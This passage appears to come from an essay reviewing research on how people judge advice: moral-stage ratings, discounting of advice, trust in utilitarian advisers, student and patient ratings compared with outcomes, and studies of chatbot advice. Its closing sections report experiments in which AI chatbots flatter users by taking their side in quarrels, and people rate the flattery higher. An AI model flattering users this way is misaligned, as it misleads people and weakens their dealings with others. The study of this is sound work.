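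Averaging also preserves mistakes that many raters share. The university students as a group placed statements between stages 4 and 5 lower than the theory predicts. Kohlberg had once noticed a similar dip in people's development and explained it by adding a stage 4½, at which people see moral rules as relative. He later revised his scoring and decided he no longer needed the extra stage. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the students' ranking of these statements or the manual's is wrong.

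In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984) repeated a 1978 analysis that had supported Kohlberg's order of stages. The oldest group in the 1978 analysis consisted of 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students in moral philosophy. For their oldest group, Hofmann and his colleagues used graduate students in education instead. They had 234 people in all rate how important the considerations in the Defining Issues Test were. This time the ratings showed no clear order of stages, and the oldest and youngest groups got almost identical average scores.

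Hofmann and colleagues suspected the test was at fault and did not reject Kohlberg's theory. Their raters judged how important a consideration was, while Boom's judged how wise it was, and people may find a simple reason important. Since Boom's raters were not moral philosophers either, the order doesn't depend on having philosophers in the sample. But it seems to depend on the question raters are asked, so a company that asks which reply they prefer might not get the same ranking as one that asks which is wiser.

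### Are the higher stages wiser?

All of these experiments count a rater as correct for agreeing with Kohlberg's order. If the higher stages aren't wiser, a rater who fails to prefer them has made no mistake. Critics have attacked the order for decades. Rest and colleagues, who defend a revised version of Kohlberg's theory, list the charges that the theory is biased against women and toward Western culture, philosophically naive, and out of touch with the morality people live by. In 2005 the psychologists Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton proposed replacing Kohlberg's approach with one based on how people behave and cooperate in everyday life. Other researchers thought this premature, because revised versions like Rest's already dealt with some of the problems.

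Some outside evidence supports the order of the stages. In large samples ranging from junior-high pupils to people with doctorates, education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores on the Defining Issues Test, and scores rise substantially during college. In one review, 32 of 47 measures of helpful behavior and good professional decisions were significantly related to the scores. But the rise during college could mean that students become wiser or that they learn how educated people talk about morality. The link to behavior is better evidence, though it doesn't show that stage 5 reasoning leads to better decisions than stage 4 reasoning.

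The political objection concerns this part of the scale. Nicholas Emler and his colleagues argued that the difference between stages 4 and 5 is the difference between conservatives and liberals. Scores on the test typically correlate between 0.40 and 0.65 with political attitudes. Rest and his colleagues reply that two things can be related without being the same, as height and weight are, and that the scores still predict other things after controlling for politics and verbal ability. Boom and his colleagues thought Emler's view could not explain why more advanced raters could order the stages clearly further up the scale than others could, but they conceded that they couldn't rule it out for the highest stages. If Emler is right, the raters may have disagreed about the top of the scale because their politics differed.

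Kohlberg also modeled his highest stage on the work of one philosopher, John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Many philosophers thought this tied the theory too closely to one school. Rest and his colleagues broadened the definition to include nearly all modern moral philosophers, from libertarians to communitarians. It still excludes theories that base moral duties on knowing God's will, and much of humanity would not accept that such theories are less wise.

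Even if the stages rank reasons correctly, they don't rank decisions. Nisan and Koriat had 49 high-school pupils choose between two actions in each of a series of dilemmas. Four weeks later, they told the pupils what the person in each story had decided, and asked for the best justification. Half the time the decision was the one the pupil had thought right. Trained scorers who didn't know the pupils' choices gave justifications of those decisions an average score of 336, and justifications of the other decisions an average of 313, a difference of about a quarter of a stage.

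In each of the eight dilemmas, pupils also gave better reasons on average for one of the two actions, whether they favored or opposed it. Yet only 55% of pupils, on average, had chosen that action. Some actions are easier to defend in impressive terms. Raters who reward good reasoning may therefore favor the letter that recommends the more easily defended action, even if the other action would be better for the woman. She may also struggle to think of good reasons for the advice she disagrees with, and so underrate that letter if her friend hasn't spelled them out.

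Her question is also the kind that Kohlberg's theory handles worst. Rest and his colleagues distinguish *macromorality*, which concerns laws, institutions and relations among strangers, from *micromorality*, which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. People admire impartiality in public matters, but in personal relationships they admire loyalty and special care. Rest and his colleagues think Kohlberg's approach is useful mainly for macromorality. A friend who tells the woman to go because her father needs her and she loves him would probably score at stage 3. A friend who discusses what grown children in general owe their parents might score higher without giving better advice.

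### Lofty words and unfamiliar arguments

Raters might also put higher-stage statements first because they sound grander. Boom and his colleagues tried to prevent this by making the statements in each set about equally long. They also found no significant relation between sentence complexity and stage. But a short, simple sentence can still sound grand if it contains a phrase like "human dignity". The instructions may even have encouraged raters to reward such language, because the wise end of the scale was also labeled "high-minded".

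Their results give some reason to doubt that grand language fully explains the rankings. If raters had been rewarding it, they should have found the top of the scale easiest to sort, assuming that the grandest words appear there. Instead, they stopped ranking statements in the scale's order near the top, and the less advanced raters did so at a lower point. The researchers could have tested the objection more directly by adding a few statements that sounded noble but meant nothing and seeing where raters put them. A stranger rating letters of advice for a company could likewise prefer a polished letter full of noble sentiments to a blunt one with better judgment.

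Testing what people remember is another way to find out whether they understood an argument or merely liked it. In *The Relation of Moral Judgment Development and Educational Experience to Recall* (Narvaez and Gleason, 2007), 37 undergraduates, 34 students at a Lutheran seminary and 16 graduate students in philosophy or political science read five short texts, then wrote down what they remembered. Four of the texts were about moral questions and contained fragments of arguments from different stages of moral reasoning. In one, a woman's best friend asks her to trespass in protest against an inhumane weapon. In another, a poor mother receives too much money from an insurance company that would never notice. The other two were newspaper pieces, one of them about euthanasia. The fifth text was a story with no moral content.

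All three groups remembered between 40% and 43% of the events in the story without moral content, so none of them simply had better memories. But they remembered different moral arguments. The graduate students' recall of stage 5 arguments was 0.93 standard deviations above the average for all readers, while the undergraduates' was 0.45 below it. For stage 1 arguments, the undergraduates were 0.43 above average and the graduate students 0.49 below. Readers who scored higher on the Defining Issues Test also remembered more stage 5 arguments, even when the researchers controlled for age and education.

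Readers also wrote down arguments that were not in the texts. In an earlier study by Narvaez, people with higher scores both remembered and invented more high-level arguments, and people distorted the stories to fit their own level. Someone who reads a wise letter may therefore remember it as a simpler letter with the same recommendation. If the friend's main point was that the woman should find out what her father wants before deciding anything, she might remember only that her friend was worried about the money.

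The experiment had only 16 graduate students, and Narvaez and Gleason deliberately left the arguments incomplete so that readers would have to fill in the rest. A letter of advice with its reasoning spelled out would be easier to follow. The experiment also didn't test whether the undergraduates failed to take in the higher-stage arguments or took them in and then forgot them. If people forget unfamiliar arguments, a woman with a friend's letter can just reread it before she decides. If they never take them in, rereading may not help much, and she would do better to ask her friend to explain.

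## Experiments on advice that looks wrong, cold or naive

A reader can understand every sentence of a letter of advice and still reject it because of the impression it makes. Advice wiser than her own will usually differ from what she would have said, so it may look wrong. It may look cold if it gives weight to people she hardly thinks about, and naive if it expects better behavior from others than she does.

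### Discounting other people's answers

In a typical experiment on taking advice, people estimate a number, see someone else's estimate, and can then revise their own. Suppose a woman guesses that people in Brazil live to 60 on average, reads that another person said 70, and settles on 62. She has moved two of the ten years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.2. Settling on 65 would have given it a weight of 0.5. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, put the usual weight at 0.2 to 0.3.

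A weight of 0.23 on the other person's guess is too low if that person guesses about as well as she does. If their errors are also unrelated, averaging the two guesses will cut her typical error by about 29%, because the errors partly cancel out. A weight of 0.23 cuts it by only about 20%.

People may favor their own estimates because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. To test this, the researchers deceived people about which opinion was theirs. They asked 99 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. The participants then went through the list again, with each earlier answer shown next to one supposedly from somebody else. For one country, the researchers showed the participant's real answer as the other person's and an arbitrary number as the participant's own. Someone who had said 65, for example, read that they had said 76 and that another participant had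 said 65.

Afterward, 23% said they had noticed something of the kind. The others gave an average weight of 0.39 to the "advice", which was actually their own opinion. At that weight, the person who had said 65 would settle on about 72, which is closer to a number they never chose. If people stuck to their views because they remembered their reasons, they should have preferred 65.

People did give this disguised advice more weight than real advice, which got 0.23. The researchers suspected that this was because people had seen the disguised number before, since people tend to believe statements they have already seen. In three further experiments, they made the two numbers equally familiar, and the weight on the disguised advice fell to between 0.22 and 0.29. People who had to answer as fast as possible discounted advice just as much, so they probably weren't inventing defenses for "their"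 number. Trouche and colleagues think that people by default distrust what others tell them, because other people's interests rarely match their own exactly. Trust in the adviser or a good argument can overcome this distrust.

These questions had known answers, and the "other participant's" estimate was the correct one except where the researchers had switched the labels. Half of the participants' guesses in two of the experiments were off by six years or more, yet people moved only about a fifth of the way toward the truth. They were rejecting better answers than their own, but they had no sign that the stranger knew more.

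Ilan Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel found that people weigh others' opinions with little bias if they haven't yet formed their own. This complicates any test of the recognition range, because raters who answer the question first, to show their own level, may then stick to their answers. Researchers could measure their level on similar questions instead.

Outside the laboratory, many people don't ask for advice. Nautilus' *Can I Give You Some Advice?* (2025) reports on a study by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues, who asked more than 3,500 adults in a dozen countries how they would make hard decisions. Only about one in ten said they would mainly consult others. Participants were even less inclined to take advice when their own interests conflicted with someone else's than when they were choosing between two attractive options, such as universities. Yet they expected other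 people to be as likely to take a friend's advice as to think things through alone.

### Making people feel ignorant

People might listen more if they first noticed how little they knew. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, tested this with statements such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off". Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5, saw how 100 economists or 100 members of the public had supposedly answered, and rated their agreement again. Both groups saw the same figures under different labels. In the first study, the economists' answers changed participants' ratings no more than the public's did, although 55% said they trusted economists on policy.

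In the next study, participants first wrote a step-by-step explanation of how trade with China affects the American economy. Trying to explain how something works often shows people that they understand it less well than they thought. These participants then moved 0.33 points toward the economists and 0.11 toward the public. In later studies, explaining how recycling works or how a helicopter flies had a similar effect, which suggested that the cause was a general feeling of ignorance.

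The first four studies had no proper comparison group. In the fifth, some participants copied out a passage of text instead of writing explanations. Those who wrote explanations moved 0.32 points toward the economists and 0.15 toward the public, while those who copied moved 0.28 and 0.16, so explaining made no clear difference. The researchers found the effect again when they pooled all five studies, with 2,862 participants, but not when they pooled only the last two. The method may work, but the fifth study, which was the best designed, doesn't support it.

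Even if it works, it affects whom people trust, not how well they judge. The participants saw opinions without reasons, so they could judge only by the label. If the woman realized how little she knows about Parkinson's disease, she would sensibly give more weight to a neurologist's forecast, but that realization wouldn't help her tell which of her friends is wiser.

### Difficulty that looks like incompetence

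Readers can also mistake something they don't understand for a fault. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed 1,634 people ten poems each. Five were by a famous poet, such as Chaucer, Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and an early version of ChatGPT had written the other five in that poet's style. People correctly identified whether a poem was by the poet or ChatGPT 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

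In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Each of ChatGPT's five poems scored higher for overall quality than any of the five by human poets. Readers gave poems lower marks when they were told that AI had written them, but they still preferred the ones AI actually wrote.

Porter and Machery think that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, assumed that a poem they liked was by a human, and mistook the difficulty of the real poets for a machine's incoherence. In the first experiment, about nine in ten participants read poetry no more than a few times a year. Experience with poetry didn't help people spot the AI poems unless they had seen the poems before.

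Whether these readers preferred worse poems is disputed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who replied directly to the study in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), thinks they did. But poetry has no answer key, and the poets owe their reputations to critics and earlier readers, who are also raters, though far more practiced. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that people who don't know a form well may mistake complexity for error, much as commentators first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a blunder. Similarly, a letter that tells the woman her question is more complicated than she thinks could seem muddled to a stranger.

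### Impartial advisers seem cold

Utilitarians believe the right act is the one that does the most good, counting everybody's welfare equally. This can require harming one person to save several, or helping strangers instead of one's own family. Psychologists have tested how people judge those who accept either conclusion.

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used a famous dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Participants read about one person who would push the stranger and another who would refuse because they thought killing was simply wrong. For each person, participants imagined having 30 cents and chose how much to send. The researchers would multiply the money, and the recipient could return some or none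 of it. On average, participants sent 63% of their money to the person who refused to push and 40% to the one who would push, and 80% preferred the refuser as a partner. The gap was similar when other participants played for real money.

Participants who would have pushed the stranger didn't send more to others who would have pushed him. The preference for people who wouldn't sacrifice him was weaker, but still clear, when he fell through a trapdoor and nobody had to touch him. However, someone who would kill a bystander is an extreme example of impartial concern, and people have obvious reasons to be wary of them.

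In *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018), Everett, Faber and colleagues tested the milder conclusion, that people should help strangers ahead of family. Some participants read about Janet, an engineer who could spend a weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding homes for families after a flood. Others read about a grandmother who could spend $2,000 on mosquito nets or on repairs to her grandson's car. The researchers varied each woman's decision and asked participants for ratings from 1 to 7.

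| Rated quality | Helped the relative | Helped the strangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Warm | 6.27 | 5.28 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants thought the two choices equally moral, but they saw the impartial woman as colder, less loyal and a worse friend. This is reasonable for someone choosing a friend, because people want special treatment from their friends. Someone choosing an adviser may need other qualities, because wise advice also has to serve the other people it affects. If a friend's letter is fair to the woman's brother and points out that he also has a family to support, the friend may seem less loyal.

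In one experiment from Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), 1,030 people in Britain read advice that supposedly came from either human experts or AI systems. One dilemma was whether a man should give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when the advice was identical. They also trusted advisers who appealed to the greater good less than those who appealed to special duties toward people close to us.

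Most participants also disagreed with the impartial advice. When the researchers adjusted for this, the distrust of advisers who recommended helping strangers disappeared. Participants had distrusted these advisers mainly because they thought the advice was wrong. Even after the adjustment, participants distrusted advisers who would sacrifice one person to save others, and this distrust was stronger toward humans than toward AI. Myers and Everett suggest that AI advisers might therefore be useful for raising options that a human would avoid mentioning for fear of seeming callous.

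People don't always prefer deontologists, meaning those who refuse the sacrifice. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) objected that researchers had relied on a small set of dilemmas.

Participants may also be wrong about whom they can trust. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018), participants expected those who refused to drop the stranger through the trapdoor to return more money in a trust game and to give more to strangers. But the refusers returned and gave no more than the others. The stakes were only 20 cents and the players were anonymous, so the result may not hold for friends. Still, this is one of the few cases in which researchers checked such an impression against people's behavior.

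### Trusting an adviser and following the advice

People sometimes follow advisers they say they trust less. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday conflicts between their own interests and other people's. An AI had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, yet the advice changed their minds just as much when they thought it came from AI. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries who also trusted AI advisers less but still shifted their judgments toward their advice.

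In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, giving good reasons for a recommendation made it no more persuasive than giving none, while absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. A sound argument did change many people's minds about the Linda puzzle, probably because its answer can be demonstrated. People seem better at rejecting what is bad than at recognizing what is good, as in Dunning's work on headlines.

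People can distrust AI and still like what it writes. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column, with advice on the same dilemmas from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The 187 raters, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when choosing between them.

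*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Nobody knows whether that made the advice wiser. Training the model to earn people's trust would probably make its advice less utilitarian, whether or not the utilitarian advice was better.

### Cynics and harsh critics seem clever

Coldness sometimes makes people seem more competent. According to *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, people see those who refuse to sacrifice one person for several as warm, and those who accept the sacrifice as competent. An adviser who thinks well of others may seem kind but not very bright.

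In a 1983 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, participants read excerpts from favorable and unfavorable book reviews and judged the reviewers. They thought the harsh reviewers were less likable but more intelligent and expert, even when independent judges had found that the favorable review was better.

In studies published in 2019, Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht found a similar belief about cynics, who think that people act mainly out of self-interest. Participants expected cynics to be better at tasks that require thinking. But when the researchers examined large international surveys that measured both cynicism and ability, they found that cynics generally did worse on the tests. More able people tended to be cynical only where their society gave them good reason to be.

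Experience may help sustain the belief, because misplaced trust is easier to notice than misplaced suspicion. If the woman relies on her brother's promise to pay for some of the care and he breaks it, she will know that she was naive. But if a third friend convinces her that her brother would never pay and she doesn't ask him, she will never find out that he would have, and the friend will go on seeming shrewd.

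These studies show that cynicism is a poor sign of intelligence, but a cynic may still be right about this brother. For all three impressions, psychologists have shown what people penalize, but seldom that the penalized advice was wiser. The life-expectancy experiments are an exception because the correct figures were known. Amabile's study comes close, although the judges who preferred the favorable review were raters too. On questions about trolleys, charity and lonely mothers, no one can say which adviser was right.

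### Is coldness a fault in the advice?

Raters who mark down a cold letter may be noticing a real failing. A wise adviser considers how the other person will take the advice, and a letter that the woman tears up after two lines won't help her, however sound its recommendation. Small changes in manner can help. In another of the 2016 experiments, participants were less harsh on the person who would push the stranger if that person said the decision had been very difficult, though they didn't entrust that person with more money. Grossmann told Nautilus that advisers should think hard about how they frame advice, for example by offering other people's views as something else to consider.

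But a rater reads a single message that the adviser wrote for someone else. The woman may have known her friend for 20 years and be so used to his bluntness that a sudden tender letter would worry her. A stranger paid to rate the letter knows none of this, can't write back, and won't have to live with the decision. The stranger's dislike of the tone is evidence of a fault only if the woman would react the same way. The experiments by Landes and colleagues also show that how much people say they trust an adviser poorly predicts whether the advice will change their minds.

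Researchers could test how much tone matters by writing a gentle and a blunt version of each recommendation. If the raters' ranking of the recommendations changed with the tone, their scores would be weak evidence of which course of action was wiser. The woman's own first reaction is also an imperfect guide, since people warm to advisers who flatter them, including chatbots.

### When rejecting advice pays

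Bad advice also looks wrong, cold or naive, so rejecting advice that gives this impression can be a sensible habit, depending on the adviser. Suppose a rater rejects 60% of the advice that is wiser than her own judgment, 10% of the advice that is equally good and 70% of the advice that is worse. The table shows what would happen to 100 pieces of advice from a weak adviser and 100 from a strong one. All the figures are invented.

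| Compared with her own judgment | Weak adviser: offered | Weak adviser: rejected | Strong adviser: offered | Strong adviser: rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiser | 10 | 6 | 60 | 36 |
| Equal | 60 | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| Worse | 30 | 21 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 100 | 46 |

Only 6 of the 33 pieces of advice she rejected from the weak adviser (18%) were wiser than her own judgment, compared with 36 of the 46 she rejected from the strong adviser (78%). She behaved the same way both times, and each rejection probably felt equally justified.

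Suppose also that she gains as much by following a wiser piece of advice as she loses by following a worse one. If she followed everything the weak adviser said, she would gain 10 times and lose 30 times, for a net loss of 20. Her habit reduces the net loss to 5, because she follows only 4 of the wiser pieces and 9 of the worse ones. She would lose nothing if she stopped asking this adviser. If she followed everything the strong adviser said, her net gain would be 50, but her habit cuts it to 21.

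Her habit does more good than harm only if the adviser offers fewer than seven wiser pieces of advice for every six worse ones. The threshold is this low because she rejects wiser advice almost as often as worse advice, so she is reacting mostly to disagreement with her own view. If she rejected only 20% of the wiser advice, the habit would help on balance until the adviser offered seven wiser pieces for every two worse ones.

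She can't tell from her rejections which kind of adviser she has, because she doesn't try the advice she rejects. She would have to find out by asking questions whose answers she can check. The same is true of a company that pays people to rate its AI system. Its raters may have learned to be suspicious when the system's advice was usually worse than their own. If they are just as suspicious of a much better system, most of the advice they reject will be wiser than theirs.

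## Ratings of teachers, doctors and chatbots compared with results

People accept help from teachers, doctors and chatbots, rate it and live with the consequences, so this help leaves a record that rejected advice does not. Researchers can sometimes measure the consequences without relying on the raters' opinions, and use them as a rough check on the ratings. This check doesn't require assuming, as Kohlberg did, that one kind of reasoning is better than another.

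The best measures of results are those a rater's mood can't affect, such as an exam that other people mark or a death certificate. A later survey is weaker, because someone who liked the help may remember it favorably.

### Students and their professors

The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random in about 30 compulsory courses, so the best students can't all choose the most popular professors. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. It concentrated on introductory calculus, where every class had the same syllabus and took the same exam at the same time. One professor graded the first question for every class, another graded the second, and so on, so a lenient professor couldn't raise the scores of just his own class. Afterward even humanities students had to take a second calculus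 course and six engineering courses, and their results in those courses showed how well their first professor had prepared them.

Each professor therefore had a student rating and measures of how much the class had gained by the calculus exam and how the same students did in later courses. Professors with higher ratings tended to have better exam results (rank correlation 0.36) but worse later results (correlation −0.31). With correlations of this size, someone who chose the higher-rated of two professors would get the one with better exam results about 62% of the time, but the one with better later results only about 40% of the time. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

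Carrell and West could only guess at the reason. All the professors saw the exam in advance. Students of less experienced professors without doctorates did better on the exam, while students of senior professors did better in later courses. Junior professors may have kept closely to what the exam would test, and senior ones may have taught the subject more broadly. If so, the students were right that the narrower teaching got them through the exam, but they couldn't yet know what they would need for aeronautical engineering.

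Having a professor who was better than about five in six of the others, instead of an average one, changed a student's result by only 5% of a standard deviation, whether in the exam or later. The scores for individual professors are also noisy. All six questions on the rating form were negatively related to later results, but three of them met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. In an earlier version that covered all subjects, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors" of later results, which is a milder claim than saying that higher ratings went with worse results. The students' ratings seem to have been a poor guide to lasting learning, but the evidence that low ratings indicated better teaching is weaker.

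### The feeling of learning

Students can also misjudge a class they have just taken. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. Every student attended two kinds of class, on different topics. In one, an experienced lecturer solved example problems while the students listened and filled in the answers. In the other, students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by a co-author who had not seen the teaching materials.

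Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. The average student in the active class therefore did better on the test than about 68% of those at the lecture, but rated their own learning lower than about 71% of them did. The students also said they would like all their physics classes to be like the lecture.

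Deslauriers and his colleagues think that students took the effort of solving problems as a sign that they were learning badly, while a fluent lecture made the material seem easy. In interviews reported in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students called the active classes disjointed and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. People could misjudge a letter of advice in the same way. The friend who tells the woman to find out what her father wants is asking her to do something difficult, so a friend who tells her what to decide may seem more helpful.

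Other students have judged such classes correctly. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students. The students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the interactive class, and this time they also felt they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations. They knew the method from working in teams during their first year. They also spent only a minute or two on each question before hearing the answer, which may have felt less like struggling.

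Even so, the students' feelings matched the results only on average. The half with better grades in the previous year felt that they had learned much more from the interactive class, but they scored just 0.05 standard deviations higher after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The weaker half made nearly all the gains in scores.

The Harvard students' reaction may be the more common one. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in courses with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. The study compared existing courses, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Deslauriers and his colleagues recommend that instructors tell students early in the semester why the harder method works.

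### Satisfied patients

Patients are often in a worse position than students to judge the help they receive, because it is hard to tell how good medical treatment was even afterward, and most people recover from most illnesses anyway. In 2012 Joshua Fenton and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, compared what American adults said about their doctors in a national survey with what later happened to those patients. The most satisfied patients went to emergency rooms less often than the least satisfied, but they spent more on health care and drugs, were admitted to hospital more often and were more likely to die over the following years.

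One explanation is that doctors who try to please their patients order tests and treatments that do more harm than good. Critics have suggested that sicker people see their doctors more often, come to know and value them, and die sooner because they are sick. Fenton and his colleagues adjusted for the illnesses and general health that people reported, but a survey measures these only roughly. Patients weren't randomly assigned to doctors, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

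In hospital studies, by contrast, higher patient ratings have tended to go with better results. In 2010 Seth Glickman and colleagues reported that American hospitals with more satisfied patients had lower death rates among heart attack patients. In 2013 Cathal Doyle and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that better patient experience usually went with safer and more effective care. Well-run hospitals may be good at both satisfying patients and treating them. But patients can also see some of the things that keep them safe, such as whether a nurse comes when called or explains what a new drug is for.

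Antibiotics provide a clearer test because doctors know when they are useless. Viruses cause most coughs and colds. Antibiotics don't act on viruses, but they can cause side effects and help bacteria become resistant. In 2018 Kathryn Martinez and colleagues found that patients who consulted doctors online about respiratory infections gave higher ratings when they got an antibiotic. In 2016 Mark Ashworth and colleagues found that English general practices that prescribed fewer antibiotics had slightly lower satisfaction scores.

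Some patients in both studies will have needed the drug. But a patient who takes an antibiotic for a cold and recovers within a week has reason to credit the doctor, because he can't tell that he would have recovered anyway. A doctor who refuses to prescribe one can still keep the patient satisfied. Rita Mangione-Smith and colleagues found that parents who expected an antibiotic for their child and didn't get one were more satisfied if the doctor told them what to do if the child didn't improve.

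### Chatbot advice that the raters never followed

Most research on advice from AI measures only how people rate it. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes several such studies, including one in which people rated an AI's moral reasoning as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than a human's. In one of the more careful studies, *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the comment with the most votes, another popular comment, and replies from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.

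The 161 raters were teachers, counselors, personal trainers and human resources workers. The researchers called them experts but conceded that the term might not technically apply. Each rater read two posts and scored all four replies to each without being told who had written them, which produced over 1,200 evaluations of 200 replies. The raters scored the AI replies higher than the human ones for effectiveness, clarity, support and fit to the person's situation. They often guessed correctly which replies came from AI and still preferred them.

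Raters scored GPT-4o slightly higher than GPT-5 on nearly every quality. The exception was *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear, where they thought GPT-5 did a little better. When they ranked the replies instead of scoring them, they placed the two models about equally.

Kumar and his colleagues concluded that progress on general tests of AI need not produce better advice. That may be true, but the ratings would look the same if GPT-5's advice had been better in ways the raters couldn't see. Nobody followed the advice in any of the 200 replies, so the study can't be used to tell which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have done what the AI suggested, or whether a blunt comment from someone who had beaten the same habit would have influenced them more.

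Length may also have affected the ratings. In a second experiment, an AI edited the top Reddit comments to improve them in two ways. Its free edits lengthened the comments from an average of 113 words to 317, and raters ranked these versions first among four sets of edited replies. The versions that followed suggestions from the earlier raters and stayed near the original length averaged 120 words and ranked last. Word Scramble players had likewise thought that advice with more suggestions was more helpful, although it didn't raise their scores.

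The researchers also asked which reply would do the most good over several months, and edited GPT-4o replies moved into first place. This question gets raters to consider the outcome that matters, but they are still predicting it.

### People who took a chatbot's advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, had 2,302 British adults talk with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

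Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, which also received suggestions from the chatbot, 59.5% said they had. People followed advice on serious matters nearly as readily as advice on small ones. More than 60% followed it even when the recommended step was hard to reverse, time-consuming or otherwise consequential.

The advice did not improve well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had talked about their problems felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because they had been thinking about them. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Researchers who measure mood only at the end of a chat can get more favorable results. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), for example, people were happier after three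 five-minute conversations with a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal.

The follow-up also shows that favorable opinions of advice can mislead. When the institute's researchers asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. Their well-being had also improved more. But the hobby group showed the same pattern, and advice on gardening would not be expected to solve marital problems, so these differences are weak evidence that the advice worked. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been both more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better.

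The trial can't show that the advice was useless, because everyone in it talked to a chatbot. Most of the problems were fairly minor, and people reported their own behavior. Two or three weeks is also too short to judge advice on something like resigning from a job.

### Flattering chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice that people like because it takes their side. They tested 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged the writer to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

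In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that researchers had set either to endorse the person's behavior or to disapprove of it. On seven-point scales, those who got the endorsing chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair, although it had only repeated their own view.

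The researchers usually didn't know who had been at fault in these quarrels, so a person who became less willing to apologize may sometimes have been right. Two other experiments avoided this problem by having participants imagine themselves as the person Reddit's users had judged to be at fault in a quarrel. The endorsing reply again made them less willing to make amends, and they again rated it higher. Telling them that a human had written the reply raised its ratings but did not change its influence. Reddit's verdicts are still opinions, though from people with no stake in the quarrel.

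The design also makes it unclear how much of the effect came from flattery. The chatbots either endorsed people or criticized them, and criticism may have made some people more willing to apologize than they would have been without a chatbot. Cheng and her colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, the flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more than the neutral one did, at least after one conversation. In another, 1,364 people were asked either to discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or to go without one. Those with the flattering version found their conversations more helpful, felt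 more understood and were more inclined to act on its advice. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They spent as much time with others as before, and they didn't become more willing to admit that they might be wrong.

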